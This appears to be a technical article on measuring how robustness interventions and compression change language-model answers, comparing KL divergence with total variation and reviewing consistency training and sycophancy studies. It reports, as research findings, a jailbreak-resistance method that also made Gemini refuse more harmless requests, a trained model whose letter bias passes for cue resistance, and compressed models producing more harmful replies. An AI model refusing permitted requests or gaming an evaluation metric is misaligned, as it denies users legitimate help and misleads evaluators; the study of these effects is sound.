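The first shift has about 27 times the KL divergence of the second, but only the second changes the answer. The base model's margin is 0.50 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so a tiny shift swaps the top two options in the second case.

Averaged over many questions, the distance between two models gives a rough idea of how many answers have changed. For compressed models, total variation gives a much better estimate than KL.

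### The smallest shift that can change an answer

Total variation adds up the differences in probability, ignoring their signs, and halves the result:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

In the first row this is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.10. Halving the sum avoids counting each shift in probability twice, once as a decrease and once as an increase.

A model's top choice can change only if total variation is at least half the base model's margin. The proof takes four steps:

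1. Call the base model's top choice A and the modified model's top choice B. The base model's gap between them, P(A) − P(B), is at least as large as its margin, because B was at best its second choice.
2. B has caught up with A in the modified model, so A's loss and B's gain must together cover that gap.
3. Total variation is the amount lost by all the options that lose probability, and also the amount gained by all those that gain it. Neither A's loss nor B's gain can exceed it.
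4. The margin is therefore at most twice the total variation.

In the first row, at least 0.25 of the probability would have to move to change the answer, and only 0.10 did. In the second, 0.01 could be enough, and 0.02 moved. Even a large shift can leave the answer unchanged if it favours the option that was already most probable.

Pinsker's inequality implies that an answer can change only if the KL divergence is at least half the square of the margin. That minimum is 0.125 nats for the first question and 0.0002 nats for the second.

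Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves the result for total variation and extends it to a whole test set. Choose any threshold *h*. Every answer with a margin below *h* might change. An answer with a larger margin can change only if its own total variation is at least *h*/2, and the average limits how many questions can reach that level. So

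share of changed answers ≤ share of margins below *h* + 2 × average TV / *h*.

If 5% of questions have margins below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.01, at most 5% + 10% = 15% of answers have changed. In Felicio's data, the actual number of changes was typically about 16% of this maximum.

### Why changes grow with the square root of KL

Suppose an intervention changes the probability of each option x by a small amount d(x). The gains and losses cancel, so the d(x) add up to zero. Expanding the logarithm in the KL formula gives one set of terms proportional to d(x), which also cancel, and leaves

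KL ≈ ½ Σ d(x)²/P(x).

Doubling every shift therefore quadruples KL, while total variation only doubles. In the first row of the table, moving 0.01 of probability from the first option to the second gives a KL of 0.00031 nats, and moving 0.02 gives 0.0012 nats.

The number of changed answers also roughly doubles. Suppose that, near zero, there are 10 questions for every 0.01 of margin, and that the intervention changes each gap between the top two options by 0.01, widening half of the gaps and narrowing the other half. About 5 answers change. If the gaps change by 0.02 instead, about 10 do. When KL quadruples, then, the number of changes doubles, which gives

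share of changed answers ≈ conversion factor × √KL.

A reduction in KL therefore implies a smaller proportional reduction in changed answers. Felicio compared Google's Gemma 3 models under ordinary 4-bit compression with versions that Google had trained to tolerate that compression. The training cut KL to between 29% and 57% of its level under ordinary compression, but top choices still changed 55% to 77% as often. The square root of the KL ratio predicted the latter percentages to within about 4%.

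### Results from 802 altered models

Felicio tested both relations on 802 altered copies of 19 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included rounding the weights, deleting some of them, removing whole layers and adding random noise. The five text collections were school mathematics, MMLU, a mixture of the two with the MMLU half translated into Portuguese, and two sets based on Wikipedia.

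Felicio ran both models on text generated mostly by the base model. At each position, Felicio compared their next-token probabilities and recorded a *token flip* if their most likely tokens differed. Token flips aren't checked against an answer key, so a switch between two equally good words counts.

The share of token flips was close to the average total variation. The median ratio of flip share to average total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. If the average total variation is 0.02, about 2.1% of top choices have probably changed, and the share usually lies between 1.8% and 2.6%.

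The conversion factor for √KL varied far more, from 0.130 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. The same KL can therefore correspond to very different numbers of changed answers.

| Average KL per token | Token flips at the lowest factor | Token flips at the highest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 nats | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.04 nats | 2.6% | 11.3% |

To see how much this matters in practice, Felicio compared pairs of altered models whose token-flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the model with more flips had the lower distance.

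| Pairs compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same base model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different base models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL thus reliably ranks alterations of one model on one set of text by how many token choices they change, but comparing KL values from different papers is riskier.

### Why the text matters so much for KL

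Most of the variation in the conversion factor comes from averaging. Suppose each of a text's 100 tokens has a KL of 0.01 nats, so the average of the square roots is 0.1. In another text, one token has a KL of 1 nat and the other 99 have none. The average KL is still 0.01, but the average of the square roots is also 0.01. If the probability of a flip at each token is proportional to the square root of its KL, the expected number of flips is ten times higher in the first text.

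Real texts differ in the same way, though less sharply. In school mathematics, the next token is often nearly certain, and a few uncertain positions account for most of the KL. Uncertainty is spread more evenly in ordinary prose, so the same average KL corresponds to more token flips. Felicio attributes 70% of the variation in the conversion factor to this effect. Total variation avoids this effect because it doesn't require taking a square root after averaging.

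Typos in perturbed questions may well make the next token less predictable, which would spread the KL over more positions. An average of 0.01 nats could then mean more changes on perturbed questions than on clean ones. Felicio did not test text with typos or hints, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A simple case shows why total variation should be so close to the share of token flips. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position, and the base model's probability for the more likely one is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. A change to the model then moves 0.01 of probability at every position, towards the more likely token half the time and away from it the other half. The top token changes only if its probability was below 0.51, which is true at 2% of positions, and the shift was away from it. Both conditions hold at 1% of positions, which matches the total variation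 of 0.01.

Real text has more near-ties than this, which adds flips. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation but few flips. Felicio found that these two differences largely offset each other. The ratio was about 1.00 on school mathematics and 1.21 on ordinary prose.

### Predictions that held and predictions that failed

A relation found in one dataset may not hold in another, so Felicio registered predictions before generating new text. The first test used answers to programming tasks and eight models from the main study.

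| Registered prediction for code | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Token flips grow as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 (a square root is 0.5) | 8 of 8 |
| Token flips per unit of total variation lie between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Total variation per unit of √KL, averaged by token, lies between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| The KL conversion factor can be predicted to within 15% from how evenly KL is spread | 3 of 8 |
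| Every kind of alteration stays within 5.5% of the same KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The square-root relationship still held, but the conversion factor did not transfer to code. Two methods that delete half of the weights typically caused 12% and 21% more token flips than the KL curve predicted. The last criterion was also very strict, since only 38% of the original model and text combinations would have met it.

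The range allowed for total variation was wide, so falling within it is weak evidence on its own. The observed ratios were between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, which is more convincing.

A second registered test used three new models, four kinds of text, and compressed models of the kind people use in practice. The ratio of token flips to total variation was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of the 38 compressed models. But on code, the typical ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 0.987 for Granite-3.3-8B, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Mistral-Nemo's ratio also varied more between altered copies than the test allowed.

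Felicio then used the conversion measured on one text to predict token flips on another. The typical error was 9.5% to 15.6% with total variation, depending on the model, and 34% to 53% with KL. Mistral-Nemo exceeded the registered limit of 10% for total variation.

Total variation was also accurate in *speculative decoding*, in which a smaller model drafts tokens and a larger target model accepts or rejects them. On two target models, it predicted the share of accepted tokens with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL, converted with factors from the main study, were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and by 18% to 22% on code.

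### A near-perfect correlation between KL and flips

Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL and flips on MMLU, across five models, each compressed in several ways. This is compatible with a conversion factor that varies fourfold.

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so a high one isn't enough to predict how many flips a given KL will produce. The correlation would be 1 whether flips were exactly 0.3 × √KL or exactly 0.6 × √KL, although the second rule gives twice as many flips for the same KL.

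All of these results also come from one benchmark, MMLU, so they don't include variation from using different text. Felicio found that changing the text while keeping the same base model changed the conversion factor 1.6- to 2.6-fold.

The compressed models also ranged widely, from 0.26% to 13.6% flips. A fiftyfold range in flips corresponds to a more than two-thousandfold range in KL, so moderate differences in the conversion factor seldom put two models in the wrong order. Even in Felicio's hardest comparison, with different models and texts, ranking by KL ordered 89% of pairs correctly.

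Another difference is that Dutta and colleagues count final answers that flip, while Felicio counts every change of token. The correlation on MMLU is therefore useful evidence that KL can track changes in final answers, which Felicio did not measure.

### From tokens to final answers

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, a token flip is usually a changed answer, but many evaluations work differently. For example, in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) measured total variation on the first token after the question, but chose each model's answer by comparing its scores for the full text of every option.

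| Model on PIQA, compressed to 4 bits | Total variation | Flipped answers | Flips per unit of total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B, uniform | 0.560 | 4.84% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uniform | 0.215 | 4.08% | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B, uniform | 0.030 | 4.08% | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B, mixed | 0.009 | 3.26% | 3.6 |

PIQA offers two options per question, so these flips include every changed answer. The Llama and Mistral models in the middle rows changed the same number of answers, though total variation was seven times higher for Llama. Over the whole table, the ratio varies about fortyfold. An evaluator can't estimate how many answers flipped from total variation unless both come from the same probabilities.

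When the answer does depend only on the next token, a theorem by Qamar and colleagues shows that grouping tokens into answers, for example by adding the probabilities of "A" with and without a space in front, never increases total variation. So if an answer's probability leads the next one's by more than twice the total variation over the whole vocabulary, the answer can't have changed. The theorem doesn't cover rescaling the letters' probabilities to add up to 1, which can increase total variation. If A and B have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 and then swap, total variation is 0.02 over the vocabulary but 0.20 over the rescaled letters.

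The number of changed answers is even harder to estimate when answers are long. If 1% of top choices change independently at each position, a 200-token solution has an 87% chance of containing at least one change. Felicio found that disagreements cluster, which would lower this figure. Most changes may only affect the wording, but one wrong digit can make the rest of the solution wrong. Felicio also gave both models the same preceding text at every position, so the measurements don't capture how an early change affects what a model writes next.

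### More changes can mean better or worse answers

Total variation, like KL, does not measure whether changes are improvements. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, at the same KL on GSM8K (0.10 nats) and with nearly equal token-flip rates. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which selects weights by both their size and the typical strength of their input activations, raised it by 4.8 points.

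Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, studied the same problem with 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model specialised in code. They write the change in accuracy as

net accuracy change = churn × (2*f* − 1),

where *f* is the share of flips that go from wrong to right. In the running example, intervention A has a churn of 6% and *f* = 0.83, while B has a churn of 30% and *f* = 0.57. Both gain 4 points. If KL predicts churn but not *f*, it can't distinguish a large gain from a large loss.

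Across all the compressed models, higher KL went with lower scores on a set of benchmarks, but this pattern disappeared among the models closest to the original.

| Rank correlation of KL with | Qwen, all 28 | Qwen, closest 17 | Devstral, all 41 | Devstral, closest 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Number of flips | +0.97 | +0.94 | +0.92 | +0.55 |
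| Share of flips from wrong to right | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.86 | −0.41 |

Among the closest models, KL still correlated with the number of flips, strongly for Qwen and moderately for Devstral, but it had no clear relation to their direction. The overall correlation looked strong because badly compressed models had both a high KL and many new errors.

This result is partly built in, because Nikolić and colleagues set the KL cutoff for the closest models so that the correlation with scores among them would not be statistically significant. They therefore repeated the analysis with every model that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and the correlations were again weak, at −0.07 and −0.23. But selecting models with similar scores also makes any correlation with score harder to detect. With about 20 models in each group, the data are compatible with a modest relationship.

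Nikolić and colleagues ran a test that doesn't depend on that cutoff. They compared one compressed Qwen model with each of five others on programming problems that only one model in the pair solved. The model with the lower KL divergence on a given problem was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

Developers comparing several robustness interventions often face a similar choice, since they will already have rejected any that obviously damaged the model. KL on clean inputs can help find the damaged ones, but choosing among the rest requires counting right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips.

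### Whether the conversion holds after robustness training

Felicio's main study covers compression and random noise, and Felicio writes that adapters and fine-tuning "must be checked, not assumed". (An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged.) One reason for caution is that the explanation for the near-one ratio assumes that shifts favour the top choice about as often as they count against it. Felicio confirmed this for compression, where typically 50.4% of the shifts at close decisions went against the top choice.

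Training against misleading hints is supposed to shift probabilities in one direction. In the two-token example, if every shift of 0.01 weakened the favourite, 2% of top choices would change instead of 1%, and the ratio to total variation would be 2. If every shift strengthened the favourite, no top choices would change and the ratio would be 0. A successful intervention could weaken the favourite on questions where the hint had misled the model and strengthen it on questions where it had not, so the overall ratio would depend on the mix of questions.

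The square-root relation could also fail when the effect is large. In Felicio's data, it held up to an average KL divergence of about 0.25 nats per token. Above that, token flips grew faster than the square root of KL.

The nearest evidence on fine-tuning is about failure rates rather than changed answers. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) varied the strength of six adapters for the same base model and measured how often each version failed. At equal strength, the adapters had different failure rates, but the rates approximately lined up when plotted against KL. KL is therefore plausibly related to behaviour in a consistent way across fine-tuned versions of one model. This doesn't establish how many answers a given KL would change, because a rise in one kind of failure is different from flips in both directions.

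An evaluator who has both models doesn't need to estimate changed answers from KL, because they can count the changed top choices in the same runs that produce KL. They could record total variation in those runs, separately for clean and perturbed questions, to test whether the ratio is also near one for that intervention.

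## Does the model resist the perturbation or ignore useful information too?

A model loses nothing by ignoring a typo, because a typo contains no information about which answer is correct. A user's hint can be useful, because users are sometimes right. An intervention that makes a model ignore all hints protects it from the wrong ones but also stops it from using the right ones. If the test set contains only wrong hints, the evaluator won't see that the model has stopped using correct ones.

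Suppose the perturbation in the running example is a wrong hint, and the evaluator adds a third version of each question in which the user suggests the right answer. Suppose also that an intervention makes the model ignore hints completely.

| Correct answers out of 1,000 | No hint | Wrong hint | Right hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 800 | 700 | 900 |
| Model that ignores hints | 800 | 800 | 800 |

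In the first two columns, the intervention adds 100 correct answers and has no side effects, but in the third it loses 100 correct answers. Ignoring hints raises accuracy on hinted questions only when more than half of the hints are wrong, assuming users are equally likely to be right on any question. If 70% of hints were right, the base model would answer 840 questions correctly and the modified model 800.

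A test with only wrong hints can favour a model that never picks the suggested option. Such a model would resist 100% of wrong hints, but it would get every question wrong when the hint is right.

### Consistency training

*Consistency training* teaches a model to answer a prompt that contains an irrelevant cue as it answers the prompt without the cue. Irpan and colleagues call the version that trains on the model's own clean answers *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), and the version that matches activations *activation consistency training* (ACT). If h is the activation of the model in training and h₀ that of the base model, ACT minimises

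average of ‖h(hinted prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, which means the text after the hint. Both objectives reward a model for behaving as if the hint were absent, whether or not the hint is right.

In these experiments the user always suggested a wrong answer. Irpan and colleagues measured resistance, which is how often the model avoided that answer, and accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions. They combined the two in a harmonic mean, 2 × resistance × accuracy / (resistance + accuracy), which is low if either is low. These were the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

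| | Avoids the wrong suggestion | Accuracy without a hint | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.0% | 90.3% | 0.881 |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 0.892 |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 0.872 |

BCT raised resistance by 3.2 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. ACT raised resistance by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, so it scored below the untrained model. Gemini had little room to improve. Gemma 2 27B avoided the wrong suggestion only 70.4% of the time before training and 82.4% of the time after ACT, with no loss of accuracy.

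Neither measure tests the model with correct hints, so a model that ignores hints could get the same score as one that weighs them well. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have learned to ignore too much.

Their experiments on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get a model to answer harmful requests, did test both whether the model resisted the attacks and whether it still answered harmless requests. BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of 105 harmless requests that looked harmful that Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%, which a test with only harmful requests would have missed.

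### Correct hints lose as much influence as wrong ones

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran the missing test. They define a *cue* as text that points to one option without giving valid evidence for it, such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with BCT, ACT and two further methods:

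- *Attention consistency training* (AttCT) matches the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, with and without the cue.
- *Rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT) samples many answers to each question and uses reinforcement learning to make the suggested letter equally common with and without the cue.

All four methods used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, with the cue always placed before the question. Gupta and colleagues then tested the models on 400 other questions, using six wordings of the cue, four positions, and both correct and incorrect suggestions. They measured two rates:

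- *Harmful-cue following* starts from the questions that a model answers correctly without a cue. It is the share on which a cue naming a wrong option makes the model choose that option.
- *Helpful-cue following* starts from the questions that a model answers wrongly without a cue. It is the share on which a cue naming the correct option makes the model choose it.

Both rates count flips between two inputs to the same model, not between the original model and the trained one. The table shows how far each rate fell after training, in percentage points, averaged over wordings and positions. To keep the comparison fair, the drop in the harmful rate is calculated only on questions that both models answer correctly without a cue, and the drop in the helpful rate only on questions that both answer wrongly without one.

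| | Harmful drop | Helpful drop | Helpful ÷ harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 30.4 | 38.4 | 1.26 |
| Gemma, ACT | 25.2 | 30.9 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.32 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 37.7 | 41.6 | 1.10 |
| Llama, BCT | 4.1 | 14.6 | 3.55 |
| Llama, ACT | 18.6 | 24.7 | 1.33 |
| Llama, AttCT | 17.1 | 23.2 | 1.36 |
| Llama, RMCT | 38.0 | 47.3 | 1.24 |

Gupta and colleagues call a method *selective* if it reduces harmful-cue following by at least 5 points and helpful-cue following by at most half as much. No method comes close to meeting this definition. The drop in helpful-cue following is 1.10 to 1.32 times the drop in harmful-cue following on Gemma, and 1.24 to 1.36 times on Llama. The Llama range excludes BCT, whose ratio is high mainly because it barely reduced harmful-cue following.

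Ratios above 1 slightly overstate the loss of helpful-cue following, because the original models followed helpful cues more often than harmful ones, which left more room for a drop. When each drop is measured relative to its starting level, helpful-cue following fell 0.84 to 1.06 times as much as harmful-cue following, again excluding Llama BCT. Both kinds of cue therefore lost about the same share of their influence.

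The two rates also come from different questions. A model is probably surer of the answers it gets right, so its responses to wrong cues on those questions may not be comparable with its responses to correct cues on the questions it gets wrong. Gupta and colleagues therefore took questions that the original and the trained model both answered wrongly, and tested each question with a correct cue and with a wrong cue before the options. After ACT training, Llama followed the correct cue on 18% of these questions, down from 66%, and the wrong cue on 15%, down from 57%. Across the four methods and both models, the drop for correct cues ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues.

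Accuracy without a cue would not have revealed this. On the main test set it fell by at most 5 points for any method, and for Llama with RMCT it rose by 4. (Gemma with BCT did lose 8 points on a separate MMLU test.)

The training targets partly explain the result. BCT trained Gemma to give its own uncued answer, which disagreed with 144 of the 239 training cues that named the correct option. In those cases, training taught the model to reject a correct hint. Gupta and colleagues also tried a version of BCT that used the answer key to correct the target whenever the cue was right, and dropped questions where both the cue and the target were wrong. This did not solve the problem. On Gemma, the harmful drop shrank from 30.4 to 22.9 points and the helpful drop from 38.4 to 24.3, which left the two nearly equal.

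Gupta and colleagues also examined a few *attention heads* (components that move information between tokens) known to carry a cue's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values without a cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors the cue still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had reduced the cue's influence but left its pathway in place, which fits the finding that the effects of correct and wrong cues weakened together.

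### Moving the hint

Consistency training worked much less well when the cue came after the answer options. The table shows the share of harmful-cue following that each method removed at each cue position.

| | Before the question (as in training) | Before the options | After the options | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
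| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

When the cue was at the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the problem, and Llama with BCT followed wrong cues more often than before training. An evaluator who tested only the trained position would conclude that ACT had nearly eliminated the problem.

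Late cues are also stronger to begin with. The original Gemma followed a wrong cue 49% of the time at the start of the prompt and 88% at the end. To check whether strength explained the difference, Gupta and colleagues compared only cues that the original model had followed at similar rates. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them, so position had an effect apart from strength. For cues before the options, most methods resisted three new wordings about as well as three wordings from the family used in training.

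Training with cues at all four positions made BCT more effective at the end of the prompt, where it removed 93% of harmful-cue following on Gemma and 55% on Llama. But on Llama, the reduction at the start of the prompt fell from 72% to 38%. Following of helpful cues still dropped more than following of harmful cues, by a factor of 1.25 on Gemma and 1.42 on Llama, so training on more positions did not make the models better at telling right cues from wrong ones.

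### A preference for one letter can pass for resistance

RMCT seems to be the most robust method when the cue moves, but on Gemma much of this robustness comes from a tendency to answer D. After RMCT, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a cue.

For example, a model that always answers D is correct only on questions where D is right. A harmful cue on one of these questions has to suggest another letter, and the model still answers D, so its harmful-cue following is 0%. It also meets RMCT's training objective perfectly, because it gives the suggested letter exactly as often with the cue as without it.

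This extreme case occurred when Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma with RMCT at seven learning rates. At five of them, the trained model gave the same letter, or no readable answer, on at least 95% of validation questions. These five models were easy to reject because their poor accuracy held the harmonic mean of resistance and accuracy to 0.35 or less, compared with 0.57 for the selected model. But the selected model had the milder preference for D, even though its accuracy without a cue was 45.8%, no lower than the original's 45.4%.

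A control estimates how much apparent resistance a letter preference creates by itself. It added a fixed amount to the original Gemma's score for each letter, the same on every question, so that the adjusted model chose each letter about as often as the RMCT model did. The adjusted model had no training against cues, yet its rate of following harmful cues of the type used in RMCT training was 34%, compared with 50% for the original Gemma and 10% for the RMCT model. The letter preference could therefore explain about 16 of the 40 points that RMCT appeared to remove, but not the other 24.

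On five types of cue absent from training, the rate of following harmful cues was 12 points lower with RMCT than with BCT. Most of this advantage disappeared when each method was compared with its own adjusted control, because RMCT's improvement over its control was only about 3 points larger than BCT's (19 against 16).

For cues after the options, Gupta and colleagues used a stricter count that treated any wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose correct answer was the letter the trained model favoured. By this count, when the cue came just after the options, RMCT removed 18% of harmful-cue following on Gemma instead of 54%, which was less than BCT's 36%. Llama had no such strong letter preference, and RMCT still removed 63% of its harmful-cue following.

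An evaluator can easily detect the problem by counting how often the model gives each letter on clean questions. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, also helps, because a model that has learned to resist hints should keep choosing the same option when its letter changes.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a control like the one Tao and colleagues used, training Gemma on BCT's target answers without showing it a cue. For the type of cue used in BCT training, this reduced how often Gemma followed harmful cues by about two thirds as much as BCT did. The same training made Llama follow wrong cues slightly more often.

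### Should an unsupported hint count at all?

One reply to these results is that ignoring correct hints does no harm if the hints never deserved any weight. A hint such as "I believe the answer is B" has the same wording whether B is right or wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a change of answer is justified by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer is correct, because an unsupported claim can be true and good evidence can point to a wrong answer. By this standard, a model that follows a bare hint to the correct answer has been lucky, and good training should produce the equal drops that Gupta and colleagues found.

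The opposing view is that a bare hint is weak evidence whenever users tend to be right. Gupta and colleagues used a rule of this kind to build targets for another version of BCT. If a user is right with probability r and a question has K options, the hint multiplies the odds of the suggested option against each other option by

r / ((1 − r)/(K − 1)).

With four options and users who are right 80% of the time, the factor is 12. A model that gives C a probability of 0.90 and B 0.05 should keep C after a hint for B, because 0.05 × 12 = 0.60 is less than 0.90. A model that gives C 0.40 and B 0.25 should switch to B. If users are right only 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the factor is 1 and the hint should change nothing. Training Gemma on targets built with r = 0.8 did not make it selective in this way (the ratio was 1.45).

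The disagreement therefore depends partly on who the users are. Gupta and colleagues' training cues were right only 20% of the time, so relying on them would not have helped the models. A doctor who suggests a diagnosis is probably right far more often.

What to measure depends on whether a model should give any weight to hints that come without evidence. If correct hints are useful, the evaluator should include right and wrong hints in the proportions expected in real use and measure accuracy over the whole mix. Following fewer correct hints then counts as damage. If hints without evidence deserve no weight, the model should stop being swayed by either kind, and damage means responding less to information that is backed by evidence. The evaluator should test for this second kind of damage in either case, because a model should not ignore good evidence.

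### When models also stop responding to evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both responses in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model answered a question correctly, they named a wrong answer and asked the model whether it was sure. They call the share of correct answers that the model abandons *unsupported yielding*. When the model answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note containing supporting evidence, and they call the share of wrong answers that it corrects *rational updating*.

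Ma and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking test, yielding fell by 32.9 points, but updating fell by 53.7. On algebra problems, yielding fell by 25.9 points and updating by 18.3. Updating hardly changed on questions about common misconceptions, and on questions about obscure people and works it rose by 9.6 points while yielding fell by 41.9. Training a model to resist pressure therefore often reduces updating, but not always. When they trained the model both to resist pressure and to update, yielding on the fact-checking test fell by 26.4 points and updating rose by 0.9. Joint training did not always work this well. For Qwen3-8B, it improved both behaviours on only one of the four tests.

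Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in larger models. They added a claim to each question and attributed it either to the user or to a source that the prompt presented as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also adopted the trustworthy source's claim only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A test of user claims alone would make Opus 5 look far more robust, without showing that it also failed to adopt most claims from trustworthy sources.

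A comparison between two models cannot show why they differ, and Opus 5 may just be less likely to change its answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore also modified the behavior of individual models, using instructions that warned only about deferring to users and, for two small open-weight models, steering. The more these changes reduced deference to users, the more they reduced the use of information from trustworthy sources (the correlation was 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones).

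### Test changes that should alter the answer

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for consistency. They distinguish *invariance*, where a change to the input should leave the output the same, from *equivariance*, where it should produce a corresponding change in the output. They warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure in degenerate ways, and that it is unclear when enforced consistency becomes harmful rigidity.

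A test set for a robustness intervention should therefore include both changes that should alter the answer and changes that shouldn't. This applies to typos and rewordings as well as hints.

| | Should leave the answer the same | Should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typo or small edit | "hypertensoin" for "hypertension" | "hypotension" for "hypertension" |
| Rewording | "most probable" for "most likely" | "least likely" for "most likely" |
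| Hint | "I think it's B", with no support | a reference note that supports B |

Hypertension is high blood pressure and hypotension is low, so a model or spell-checker that treats them as variants of one word could give dangerous advice. The same behaviour would look like robustness in a test with only harmless typos. The number-changing typos described earlier also belong in the right-hand column, if the evaluator works out the new correct answer.

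The base model and the modified model should both answer both sets of questions. Among the questions whose answer should change, the right-to-wrong flips, which the base model answers correctly and the modified model doesn't, show where the intervention has made the model rigid. KL divergence between the base model on the clean question and the modified model on the altered one can't replace this measure, because it would be zero for a model that ignored the change.

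The two kinds of change should appear on the same questions and in the same positions. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty or placement could be mistaken for selectivity. The supporting notes that Ma and colleagues used were meant to point to the correct answer, so a model that copied any note would have scored well on them. Adding notes that are irrelevant to the question, or that name an option without giving a reason, would show whether the model responds to the evidence or only to the label "reference note".

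## How large must a difference be before it counts?

An unchanged model can answer the same question differently on two runs. The share of answers that change in this way is the *noise floor*, and an evaluator needs to know it before crediting flips to an intervention. Counts also depend on which questions are in the test, so another 1,000 questions would give somewhat different results. Significance tests and confidence intervals account for this variation from the choice of questions.

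### Answers that change without an intervention

The noise floor depends on how the model's tokens are chosen. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, while *sampling* draws each token at random according to the probabilities. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared small chat models with copies compressed to 8 and 4 bits. Each model received 562 harmful requests along with the first few words of a compliant reply, and another language model judged whether the continuation was harmful. The table shows how often that judgement differed between two runs.

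| Runs compared | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original twice, greedy | 0% | 0% |
| Original and 8-bit copy, greedy | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Original and 4-bit copy, greedy | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| Original twice, sampled | 15.1% | 18.9% |
| Original and 4-bit copy, sampled | 18.1% | 19.4% |

The greedy rerun reproduced all 100 replies per model token for token. With sampling, two runs of the original model differed almost as often as a run of the original and a run of its 4-bit copy. The rate was higher with the 4-bit copy by 3.0 points for Qwen (95% interval −0.7 to 6.8) and 0.5 points for Llama (−3.2 to 4.1), but neither difference is clearly above zero.

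A model's behaviour can change meaningfully even when churn is near the noise floor. Under greedy decoding, 4-bit compression changed the judgement on about 100 prompts for each model. Llama's changes cancelled exactly, but Qwen's went towards harmful content 68 times and away from it 33 times, raising its rate of harmful replies by 6.2 points. Random disagreement adds flips in both directions, which inflates churn and makes the net change less precise but doesn't consistently push it one way.

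A greedy floor of zero can also give false reassurance. The 8-bit copies predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, and the overall rate hardly changed, yet the judgement changed on about 10% of prompts. Many replies were close to the boundary between complying and refusing. Kaya attributes the changes to tiny shifts that altered an early token and, with it, the rest of the reply. Any intervention that changes the weights will probably cause some such flips, whatever its purpose.

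Even with greedy decoding, the software that runs a model can change the model's answers. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can alter the last digits of a probability. This can change which answer the model chooses when two are nearly tied. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured this effect in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, using two models that choose from a fixed set of options. The table gives the number of changed choices out of 2,400.

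| What changed | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the llama.cpp engine, 16-bit weights | 0 | 0 |
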